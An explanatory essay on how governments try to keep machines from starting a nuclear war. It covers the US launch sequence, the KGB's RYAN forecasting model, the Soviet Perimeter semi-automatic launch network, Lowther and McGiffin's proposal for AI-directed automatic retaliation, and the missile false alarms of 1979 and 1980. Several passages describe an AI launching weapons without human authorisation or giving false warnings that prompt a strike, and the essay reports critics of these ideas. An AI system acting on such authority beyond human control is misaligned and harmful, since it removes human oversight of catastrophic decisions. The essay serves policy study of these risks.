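# Agreements to keep machines from starting a nuclear war

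## How a nuclear strike is ordered and where a machine could trigger one

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Each relies on people, sensors, computers and communication links to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. Specialists call this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Computers have been part of it since the Cold War. Armed forces are now considering artificial intelligence (AI) for warning, planning and advice, which has revived the worry that a machine might fire a nuclear weapon by itself, report an attack that is not happening, or give advice that leads a government to strike first. Governments have used treaties, bilateral agreements, public statements and rules for their own forces to try to keep machines from starting a nuclear war.

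How much protection these agreements give depends on where in the launch process the machine sits. The American process is the easiest to follow because so much about it is public, but it is only a rough guide to other states' processes. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) structures as opaque and very different from one state to the next.

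### From warning to launch

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask military leaders for advice but does not need anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

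Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the US nuclear posture, estimated the timing of the steps in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). He considered the hardest case, a Russian missile attack on the United States. His timeline is an outsider's reconstruction, not an official schedule.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of the missile |
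| 4 | Early-warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and gives an identity code |
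| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room writes and sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US soil |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch |

The warning system has the first ten minutes to detect and assess a possible attack. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's nuclear handbook, divides this work into four steps. First, sensors detect an event, and second, analysts combine the sensor data with intelligence. Third, the analysts test whether the warning is valid, with the help of automated displays and voice calls to the sensor sites. Fourth, the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. To raise confidence, the department looks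 for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar.

A single broken sensor should therefore not be enough to start a war, but in Blair's timeline the president's first briefing relies on only one kind of sensor. Satellites detect the launch within a minute, while the missiles come into radar view only after minute ten. Any radar confirmation arrives while the president is already weighing the options.

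The briefing takes place on a conference call. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase containing the war plans. The president can pick a prepared option or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command (the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces) to draw up another. Blair (2018) reports in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes the president and the head of Strategic Command were the only people on it.

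Once the president has chosen a war plan and given the identity code, the war room sends a message shorter than a tweet. It contains the war plan, the time to begin, a code that unlocks the weapons and another code for the crews to check. The crews open a safe and compare the codes inside with the one in the message. Submarines have a further step involving two senior officers, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Crews of the Minuteman, the US land-based missile, can finish their checklist in little more than a minute.

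Accounts differ on how a launch order reaches the crews. In the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations*, it passes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the combatant commanders. In Blair's account, the war room transmits it straight to the crews, and senior commanders receive it at the same moment, too late to stop it. Crews can check the codes in the order but not who sent it. The war room and the alternate command centres hold all of those codes, and a crew that finds a match assumes that the president sent the order. Blair knew of one exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

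According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer to US shores would take perhaps half as long. Some analysts conclude that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair puts it at six minutes or less in some high-threat situations, after a briefing of as little as 30 seconds. In the 2019 timeline, the president starts to deliberate after ten minutes, and the first launch comes about five minutes after the decision. Those two periods alone would take up the whole flight of a submarine missile, so some of the steps would have to go faster, or the missiles would hit before the United States could launch.

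A war that grew out of fighting in Europe, or a small attack, might leave a president hours to decide. US submarines at sea would probably survive a strike on American territory, so the president could also choose to wait.

Other safeguards protect the weapons themselves. The two-person rule requires at least two cleared and trained people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* ranks this rule as the most important part of procedural security. Missile crews cannot launch without a code from outside. Many weapon systems have a permissive action link, a coded lock that blocks arming or launching until someone enters the right combination. A switch inside the warhead closes the firing circuit only when it receives a unique pattern of electrical pulses. The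 design rules forbid storing that pattern in the weapon, so a person has to enter it.

These safeguards protect against a rogue officer, a thief or a lightning strike. They don't stop a valid order from a president who mistakenly believes missiles are on their way, because the codes match and the locks open as designed.

### Before the warning, on the warning, after the impact

A pre-emptive strike is a first strike made in the belief that the opponent is about to attack. No enemy missile has been launched, so the decision depends on a judgement about the opponent's intentions. Under launch on warning, a government launches after sensors report incoming missiles but before any warhead has exploded. Under retaliation after impact, it launches only after warheads have exploded, so it knows the attack is real but must absorb it first. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, wanted the United States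 to give up first use and launch on warning and keep only retaliation after impact.

Launch on warning is less distinct from pre-emption than it seems. When sensors falsely report an attack, a launch on warning is a first strike, even if the president believes it is retaliation.

American officials and their critics disagree about how far the United States depends on launching early. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* points out that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that US forces can withstand an initial attack and that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. But General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces quoted by Blair, said that although policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave, the people who ran operations never accepted this and built a system that pushed the president to launch before the first warhead arrived. Blair calls this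 pressure "jamming", and in 2018 he still found it in nuclear exercises. As a presidential candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the quick-launch capability an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation" in a speech cited by the National Security Archive, but the capability was still in place when he left office.

In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) advise against giving up the ability to launch promptly. They argue that it complicates an adversary's planning and so makes an attack less likely. They also point out that a president can always wait and gather more information. They recommend earlier warning, better-prepared advisers, and forces and command links that are harder to destroy.

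Much then depends on whether a president with seven minutes to decide, surrounded by officers working through checklists, would use the freedom to wait. The Cold War offers little evidence because, according to Blair, even the closest false alarms never reached the president. He adds that ambiguous missile launches did reach presidents several times in the decade before 2018.

### Why two sides that want peace might still attack

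Two countries can feel pressure to strike first even if neither wants a war. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot out of the same fear.

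Schelling wanted to know whether such fears reinforce each other when both sides are rational. Suppose that peace is worth 1 to each side and that a war which both start together is worth 0. A side that attacks by surprise gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. As long as *h* is less than 1, both prefer peace. Suppose also that there is a known probability *P* that the opponent will attack through madness or accident. Holding back is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* on average, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so holding back is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*. If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, holding back is better as long as *P* is below 50 per cent. If it is worth nine tenths as much, the limit falls to 10 per cent.

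Below the limit, worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing, and two well-informed, rational players both hold back. Once the danger from even one side passes the limit, both attack. This differs somewhat from what the burglar story suggests, because there is no gradual spiral.

Schelling's model produces a spiral of mutual fear once the players have warning systems that can be wrong. Such a system can miss an attacking aircraft by mistaking it for a seagull, or raise a false alarm over a real seagull. For a given amount of money and skill, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real one, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent then has more reason to fear an attack and adjusts its own system in the same way. There are exceptions, such as when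 the opponent has also become harder to surprise, but ordinarily both governments end up in more danger even though each acted sensibly.

In the symmetrical version of the model, two sides required to have identical systems would do best to agree to have no warning system at all, if they could enforce the agreement. No government is likely to go that far. But the model still provides the best theoretical case for agreements in this field, because neither side can safely make its trigger less sensitive alone, and both gain if they do it together. Schelling noted that more money and ingenuity can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. A good enough machine might do this, but one that was only faster would not if frightened officials tuned it never to miss an attack.

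### Four routes from a machine to a first strike

The most familiar fear is that software with launch authority determines that an attack is under way and sends the order itself. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, knows of no serious proposal to give a computer that decision, and regards talk of handing the launch codes to ChatGPT as a caricature. Perimeter, a Soviet network for semi-automatic launch, is the usual historical example of a step in this direction. In the American sequence, such a machine would need only access to the war room's codes, because the crews act when the codes match.

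A machine can also report an attack that is not happening. Dumbacher, who worked on the US commitment to keep the decision with humans, considers inaccurate information in intelligence or command systems the main danger that AI brings to nuclear forces. One reason is that machine-learning systems learn from large numbers of past cases, and, as Su and colleagues observe, there have been very few nuclear crises. The two-sensor rule helps when one sensor fails, but not when the error enters after the data have been combined. Lin gives the example of the training tape that set off an American alarm in November 1979. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data of a real attack, so an AI that had only those data would almost certainly have judged the attack real. Someone had to look outside the data to see the mistake. Dumbacher also mentions faked images and recordings in the news or on social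 media that distort what leaders believe in a crisis.

A machine could also influence a strike less directly, through decision support, which is software that summarises, predicts or recommends while a person formally decides. US commanders want more of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, on using AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" with a human still in the loop. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A president with six or seven minutes to decide would have little time to check.

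Chambers and colleagues recommend better tools for presenting information to the president and earlier recognition of signs that an adversary is preparing to act. Earlier warning may well allow more time to think, as they intend. But a forecast can also provide the reason for a pre-emptive strike, because it can convince leaders that an attack is coming before any missile has been launched. While a false sensor report can cause a mistaken launch on warning, a false forecast can lead a country to strike first, and there will be no radar track to contradict the forecast.

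Finally, a government could authorize a machine in advance to launch a strike in a crisis, as it has done with people. Blair writes that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan extensively delegated the power to release nuclear weapons to military commanders, and that Washington rolled the practice back at the end of the Cold War because it could weaken civilian control. With a machine, the leader would set the conditions for a launch and switch on the authority as tension rose, and the machine would act if it determined that the conditions had been met. This would be most tempting to a government that expected to lose its leaders or its communications in the first minutes of a war.

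An AI could trigger a nuclear strike even if it had no authority over nuclear weapons and was not part of any country's NC3. Lin imagines an AI permitted to attack, by non-nuclear means, the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional forces. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might mistake their loss for the start of a nuclear attack and launch the first nuclear strike itself.

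### What a human in the loop prevents

Governments have mostly answered these fears by promising human control, usually described as keeping a "human in the loop". This means the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can only intervene to stop it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the stricter meaning to a definition the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012 for weapons in general.

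A machine could still have launch authority if a human is only "on the loop", supervising it with the power to stop a launch, rather than "in the loop", where a launch requires a human decision. In Blair's timeline, about five minutes pass between the decision and the first launch. In that time, the supervisor would have to notice the machine's order, recognise it as a mistake and stop it.

Neither arrangement prevents a war started by a false report of an attack. If the president believes the report and authorises a response, the war is a mistake even though a human was in the loop throughout. Much the same is true of decision support, where by definition a person makes the formal choice. A rule against these two dangers would have to cover the information and advice that reach the leader. It could, for instance, require people to check a machine's warning against evidence from outside the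 machine, and could also give them more time to do so.

Launch authority given in advance is the hardest kind to classify, because somebody did authorise the launch, perhaps days earlier and on conditions that seemed clear at the time. A government could call that a human in the loop, and nothing in international practice would prove it wrong. Su and colleagues found broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but no shared definition of that control or of which actions it must cover. Some of the national pledges cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the information behind it.

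### Treaties, executive agreements, political commitments and national rules

These promises differ in whom they bind and in how easily a government can drop them.

A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. In American practice, the word covers only agreements that a president may ratify with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can conclude an executive agreement without that vote, and it can bind the United States just as firmly towards other countries. Executive agreements are quicker to make but have less domestic support, so the distinction may matter a good deal when another country judges whether the next president will honour the agreement.

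A political commitment is a government's public promise that is not binding under international law. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made one in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state that broke this commitment would lose trust and perhaps provoke a response in kind, but the other side would have no legal claim.

A national rule is a law, directive or policy that a state sets for its own forces. It can affect daily practice more than any international text, because superiors can punish officers who disobey it. But it gives other states no rights, and the government that made it can change it alone. Such rules also vary in strength. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 is part of a statute but is weaker than a ban. It provides that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity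 of nuclear safeguards", and the Congressional Research Service classes it as a policy statement.

Whether an agreement is legally binding is also separate from verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping the agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but they have far less to examine when the limits apply to software in a command centre. Lin thinks international limits on AI in nuclear forces are unlikely because verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, and puts more hope in limits that states impose on themselves.

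## Two Soviet systems: a computer forecast of attack and a semi-automatic launch network

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union began using machines in two parts of its nuclear decision-making. The KGB, its security and intelligence service, ran a computer model that estimated the danger of an American surprise attack. The armed forces built Perimeter, a partly automatic network for launching Soviet missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Both systems were secret, and no treaty or public promise covered either. Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", is far better known, but the computer model was more relevant to a decision to strike first.

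### The KGB's computer model

Most of what is public about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), an American review of the years when Soviet leaders seemed to fear a sudden nuclear strike. The review drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It stayed secret until 2015, when the National Security Archive obtained it after a 12-year fight.

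According to the Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer judge the strategic balance without such a model. The model's name, VRYAN or RYAN, abbreviates the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB's worldwide search for signs of such an attack became known as Operation RYAN.

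The model scored the Soviet Union's strength on a scale that put the United States at 100. It contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed in new data, and the state planners supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

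The model's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike with a score of 60, though they preferred 70. Some people in the KGB hoped at first that new technology would raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

Such a score does not measure the other side's intentions. KGB analysts inferred those by assuming that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack. In terms of Schelling's model, they were estimating *P*, the chance that the opponent would attack, from relative strength. Soviet economic stagnation would therefore have raised their estimate of the danger of war, whatever the United States was planning.

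The rules for reporting probably made the fear worse. The party had warned its intelligence services not to overlook a possible American missile attack, and the KGB urgently ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was preparing one. These officers had more to lose by missing a sign than by sending a false one. Schelling expected a frightened government to tune its warning system the same way. Soviet leaders then received the results of the search they had asked for, along with a monthly report from the model. The KGB was already using the model for an assessment in early 1981, according to *A Cold War Conundrum*, a 1997 CIA study.

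It is much less clear how the leaders used the model. The Board knew of no military plan tied to it and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans from its scores. It still suspected that the leaders took the model seriously, because nearly all of them had trained as engineers and a numerical score made a confusing subject look scientific. Soviet doctrine also favoured striking first, and in exercises Soviet forces regularly pre-empted a NATO nuclear strike. According to one sentence in the review, the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of a score below 40. Censors blacked out the start of that sentence, which presumably gave the source, so it is hard to know how reliable the claim is.

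In another study, the CIA concluded that Soviet leaders wanted RYAN's data more for pre-emption than for retaliation, because they would need warning to attack new American missile sites first. But American analysts have disagreed for decades about how real the scare was. In two estimates in 1984, the US intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed their statements as propaganda. The Board thought this far too confident. It pointed to Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, during which the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The Board presented its own interpretation as plausible but based on incomplete evidence.

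The score fell well below the level that the KGB's experts considered safe, but the Soviet Union did not attack. There is good evidence that the forecast existed and was gloomy, but rather little evidence that it brought the leadership close to war.

### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders had practical reasons to doubt that they could retaliate. According to the Board, only about 15 to 18 per cent of their missile submarines were normally at sea, and the bombers would have needed many hours, perhaps days, to get ready. Probably no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and they would have had at most ten minutes to do so. Three general secretaries, all old or ill, died between November 1982 and March 1985. In late 1983 NATO began to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about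 eight minutes. The missiles could not actually reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources credited them with a longer range.

The journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* is the best-known history of Perimeter, explained the system in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). A Soviet leader who received warning of an attack could switch it on, passing the decision about retaliation to three or four duty officers in a concrete globe buried outside Moscow. The officers had a checklist of three conditions: the system had been switched on, they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders, and seismic and other sensors showed nuclear explosions. If all three were met, they could launch command rockets, whose radio transmitters would broadcast the launch order to the nuclear missiles.

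Bruce Blair revealed the system to the public in a newspaper article and reconstructed a test of it held on 13 November 1984. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and on American officials who corroborated key details. In the test, the general staff sent an activation message, with part of the unlock codes, from a mock war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within range of the missile fields in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space, and a long-range missile launched from its silo toward a target area in Kamchatka. In a war, several such rockets would have crossed all the Soviet missile fields in about 30 minutes, and the missiles would have fired without any action by their crews.

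### Whether the officers could refuse

Several people with access to insiders report that the Soviet Union considered a version with nobody in the bunker. Hoffman says that Soviet leaders had plans drawn up but backed off because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. In that interview he calls this version the "Dead Hand", although elsewhere he uses the name for Perimeter as the Soviet Union built it. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave more detail in a 1993 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He and his staff had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets by itself if seismic, light and radiation sensors registered an attack and the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and the party secretary in charge of military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev,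 the chief of the general staff, rejected it on the advice of another general, and according to Surikov the trigger "was never realized". The interviewer worked from notes, but Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel and communications specialist, worked on Perimeter in 1984 and saw it go on combat duty the next year. Hoffman's tribute to him in West Hawaii Today (2012) describes Yarynich's visits to the bunkers where a few officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate.

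Blair gives these officers a smaller role. He writes that the small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else is automatic, which leaves open whether the team could have refused to launch. Yarynich helped both Blair and Hoffman, so their accounts are not fully independent. The Independent reported that other specialists consulted in 1993 thought Blair's account unlikely but by no means impossible. An article in War on the Rocks is closer to Hoffman's account, describing a system that gives launch authority to a lower-level official.

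The rejection of Surikov's trigger suggests that senior officers thought having a person in the bunker made a difference. It is unclear how much, since the officers in the bunker would have been cut off from their superiors, with instruments showing nuclear explosions and a checklist to follow.

Russia appears to have kept the system. The commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Viktor Yesin, who commanded the same forces in the 1990s, said in an interview quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* that it was working and "has even been improved", but did not say how. Some media reports claim that Perimeter now uses AI, though neither officer said so or said whether people still sit in the bunker.

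### The case that automatic retaliation prevents a first strike

A leader who hears that missiles are coming may not be sure that the report is true. Launching at once could start a war over a false alarm, but if the leader waits and the report is true, nobody may be left to give the order. The leader can instead switch on Perimeter and wait. If the report was false, nothing explodes and the command rockets stay on the ground.

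This dealt with part of a Soviet problem. Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was to strike pre-emptively, mainly because the people who knew the forces best did not believe the forces could absorb an attack and still respond effectively. Launching under attack was a much less attractive fallback. But Surikov's doubts covered the missiles and launchers as well as the communications, and Perimeter protected only the order to fire. Yesin said of the present system, too, that Russia could launch only the missiles that survived the first attack. So Perimeter could have reduced, but not removed, the pressure on a Soviet leader to strike first.

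Automatic retaliation may also discourage the opponent from attacking, who gains less from a surprise attack if killing the leadership no longer prevents retaliation. In Schelling's model that lowers *h*, so the opponent holds back even at a higher risk of being attacked. An article in War on the Rocks uses Schelling's "little black box", an imagined device that launches by itself, to argue similarly that the more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by testing the other side's nerve.

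This works only if an enemy knows about the system, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Yarynich later told Hoffman that the secrecy was "utter stupidity". Hoffman guesses that Soviet leaders feared the United States would target the system if it found out. Accounts differ on when the United States learned of it. Hoffman says that Americans found out only after the Soviet collapse. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) write in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that Washington found out and then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. Blair's account of the 1984 test fits Hoffman's version better, since US intelligence tracked both missiles and the launches seemed unremarkable.

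Despite these benefits, the system carried the risk of a mistaken launch. Blair thought it impossible to know how likely an accidental launch was, but considered it clearly more likely in a crisis, which is when leaders would switch the system on. Events other than an American attack, such as an accident with a Soviet weapon or a strike by a third country, could also cause lost contact and nuclear explosions. Officers in a sealed bunker would have had trouble telling the difference.

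Perimeter could retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, whereas the KGB's model could give a leader who believed it a reason to attack first.

### Lowther and McGiffin's American version

The United States also had rockets for broadcasting launch orders, but a person had to decide to use them, as The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* points out. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed that the country consider a system in which the president would choose responses in advance and an AI would detect an attack, select the appropriate response and direct the forces. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. A hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after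 launch.

Lowther and McGiffin discussed three other solutions. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of pre-empting an attack when intelligence warned of one, or place missiles close to its adversaries so that they felt the same pressure. They said that finding some answer mattered more than which one the country chose. They also admitted that an AI could not learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learns the board game Go.

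They presented their system as more capable than Perimeter because it would assess the incoming threat itself, but this is also its main weakness. Field (2019) observed in *Strangelove redux* that such a system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before launching. Perimeter can ignore a false alarm because it waits for explosions. The American system would launch on warning, so only the quality of its sensors and software would protect against a false alarm.

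The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Field interviewed, doubted that software could be good enough, because developers would have to train a warning algorithm entirely on simulated data. He also worried about automation bias in the people around the machine. Field describes an experiment with pilots who had said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they reported supporting evidence that had never existed. Horowitz feared that a future Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile alarm in 1983, might not use his judgement, or might not be there.

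O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the premise that warning time was shrinking. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives the president more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports, but it cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast are a serious danger to Washington, but they have been one for decades.

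O'Brien also doubted that a machine could interpret a crisis. A Go program always has complete information about the board, whereas a nuclear command system would receive false data planted by the enemy and lose sensors and communication links as the fighting went on. AI has improved greatly since 2019, which weakens the general objection that computers handle ambiguity badly, but better reasoning cannot replace the data lost with a destroyed satellite or reveal an attack that no working sensor has detected. O'Brien preferred simpler measures, such as mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft and sealed letters of instruction for submarine commanders.

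Lowther (2019) replied in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had attacked a straw man. He wrote that people also make mistakes under stress, and that the United States has avoided disaster by adding layers of protection, not by demanding perfect individuals. An AI would need the same layers. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares a fallible machine with a perfect officer, but it doesn't address the objection that the president could simply wait.

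Five years after the original article, Lowther and McGiffin described the design in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would review possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the choice that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a stored choice and authorise the launch itself. Wherever the system used AI, several algorithms of different designs would have to reach the same result, and a person would step in if they did not. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch.

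Announcing the switch would avoid the Soviet mistake of keeping it secret. Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch faults in any one of them, but not an error in the data they all share, such as the training tape that caused the American false alarm of 1979. An adversary who believed the announcement would also have a new fear, that an error in American sensors could start a war without any American deciding that day to start one.

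More fundamentally, the United States needs the proposed system less than the Soviet Union did. Soviet leaders doubted that their forces could retaliate, because few of their submarines were at sea and the whole arsenal depended on two or three old men. American submarines would probably survive a first strike, and Horowitz argued that a country confident of its ability to retaliate can accept shorter warning. The former officials in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* also discuss why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. The first alternative that Lowther and McGiffin themselves list, forces that can better survive an attack, would give the United States most of the stability they want without the risk of launching on a false alarm.

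### What a ban on automatic launch would miss

A treaty that banned automatic nuclear launch would have covered Surikov's trigger, but probably not Perimeter as the Soviet Union built it, as long as the duty officers were at their posts. Moscow could have argued that they made the decision. To close that gap, the treaty would have to specify what the person must be able to do, such as refuse to launch without disobeying orders, and whether switching on the system in advance counts as a human decision. North Korea's 2022 law, which provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command, raises the same problem.

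Whether an agreement would prohibit Perimeter depends on its exact wording. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in the authorisation or execution of a launch. A rule about authorisation alone would still allow Perimeter if its officers could refuse to launch, but one that also covered execution might prohibit its last stage, in which missiles fire on a radio signal without their crews. If the rule applied only to AI, it might not cover the original Perimeter, because a network of sensors, radios and rockets can work without AI.

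None of these versions would cover the KGB's model. The model was not connected to a weapon, and if the Politburo had ordered a pre-emptive strike because the score had dropped to 39, people would have made the whole decision. Limiting that danger would take a rule about evidence, such as a requirement that no government raise its nuclear alert because of a forecast alone. Other countries would find it very hard to check whether a government was following such a rule. Perimeter at least had rockets to watch, and American intelligence followed its 1984 test from launch to impact, but nine years passed before Blair told the public how the order to fire had been sent.

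## False missile warnings and the agreements to exchange warning data

Missile-warning systems have often reported attacks that were not happening. The four best-known cases occurred in November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995. Soviet leaders could argue for months about a forecast from the KGB's model, but duty officers had only minutes to assess these alarms. In the first three cases the officers recognised the mistake, mostly from evidence that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. Washington and Moscow had meanwhile begun to sign agreements on exchanging warnings and explanations, but the agreements fitted the actual errors less well than one might expect.

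### November 1979: test data on a live display

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command post in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers, had somehow crossed into the live warning display, and investigators could never reproduce the fault. Press reports had blamed someone who loaded the wrong tape. According to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), the warning looked like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos, unlike any earlier false warning. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a headline from a later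 National Security Archive document release.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), describes how officers spotted the error. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the warnings conflicted. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working normally. By Brown's account, a conference of senior officers dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

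This qualifies Lin's conclusion that an AI with only the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real. The simulation had replaced the processed data on NORAD's display but had not affected the data coming directly from the sensors. An AI would therefore have had the evidence to identify the warning as false unless it received only the display data.

Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without Carter aboard. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing mentally to launch.

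Brown also wrote that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days. On 5 March 1980 a radar site under test matched a simulated target to a real one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). The next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. NORAD caught both errors immediately, the second because everyone concerned had known about the test for 72 hours. Later that year NORAD adopted a better remedy by opening a test centre physically separate from the warning system. It had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm, but the request failed for lack of money.

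The Soviet Union also had false missile warnings. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, describes a senior party official's visit to a radar site in the Far East in January 1978. The commander ran the live computer in training mode to show how it worked, but did not tell headquarters. A false alarm about a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff, and officers called it off about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land.

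### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros for the number of missiles. In early summer 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

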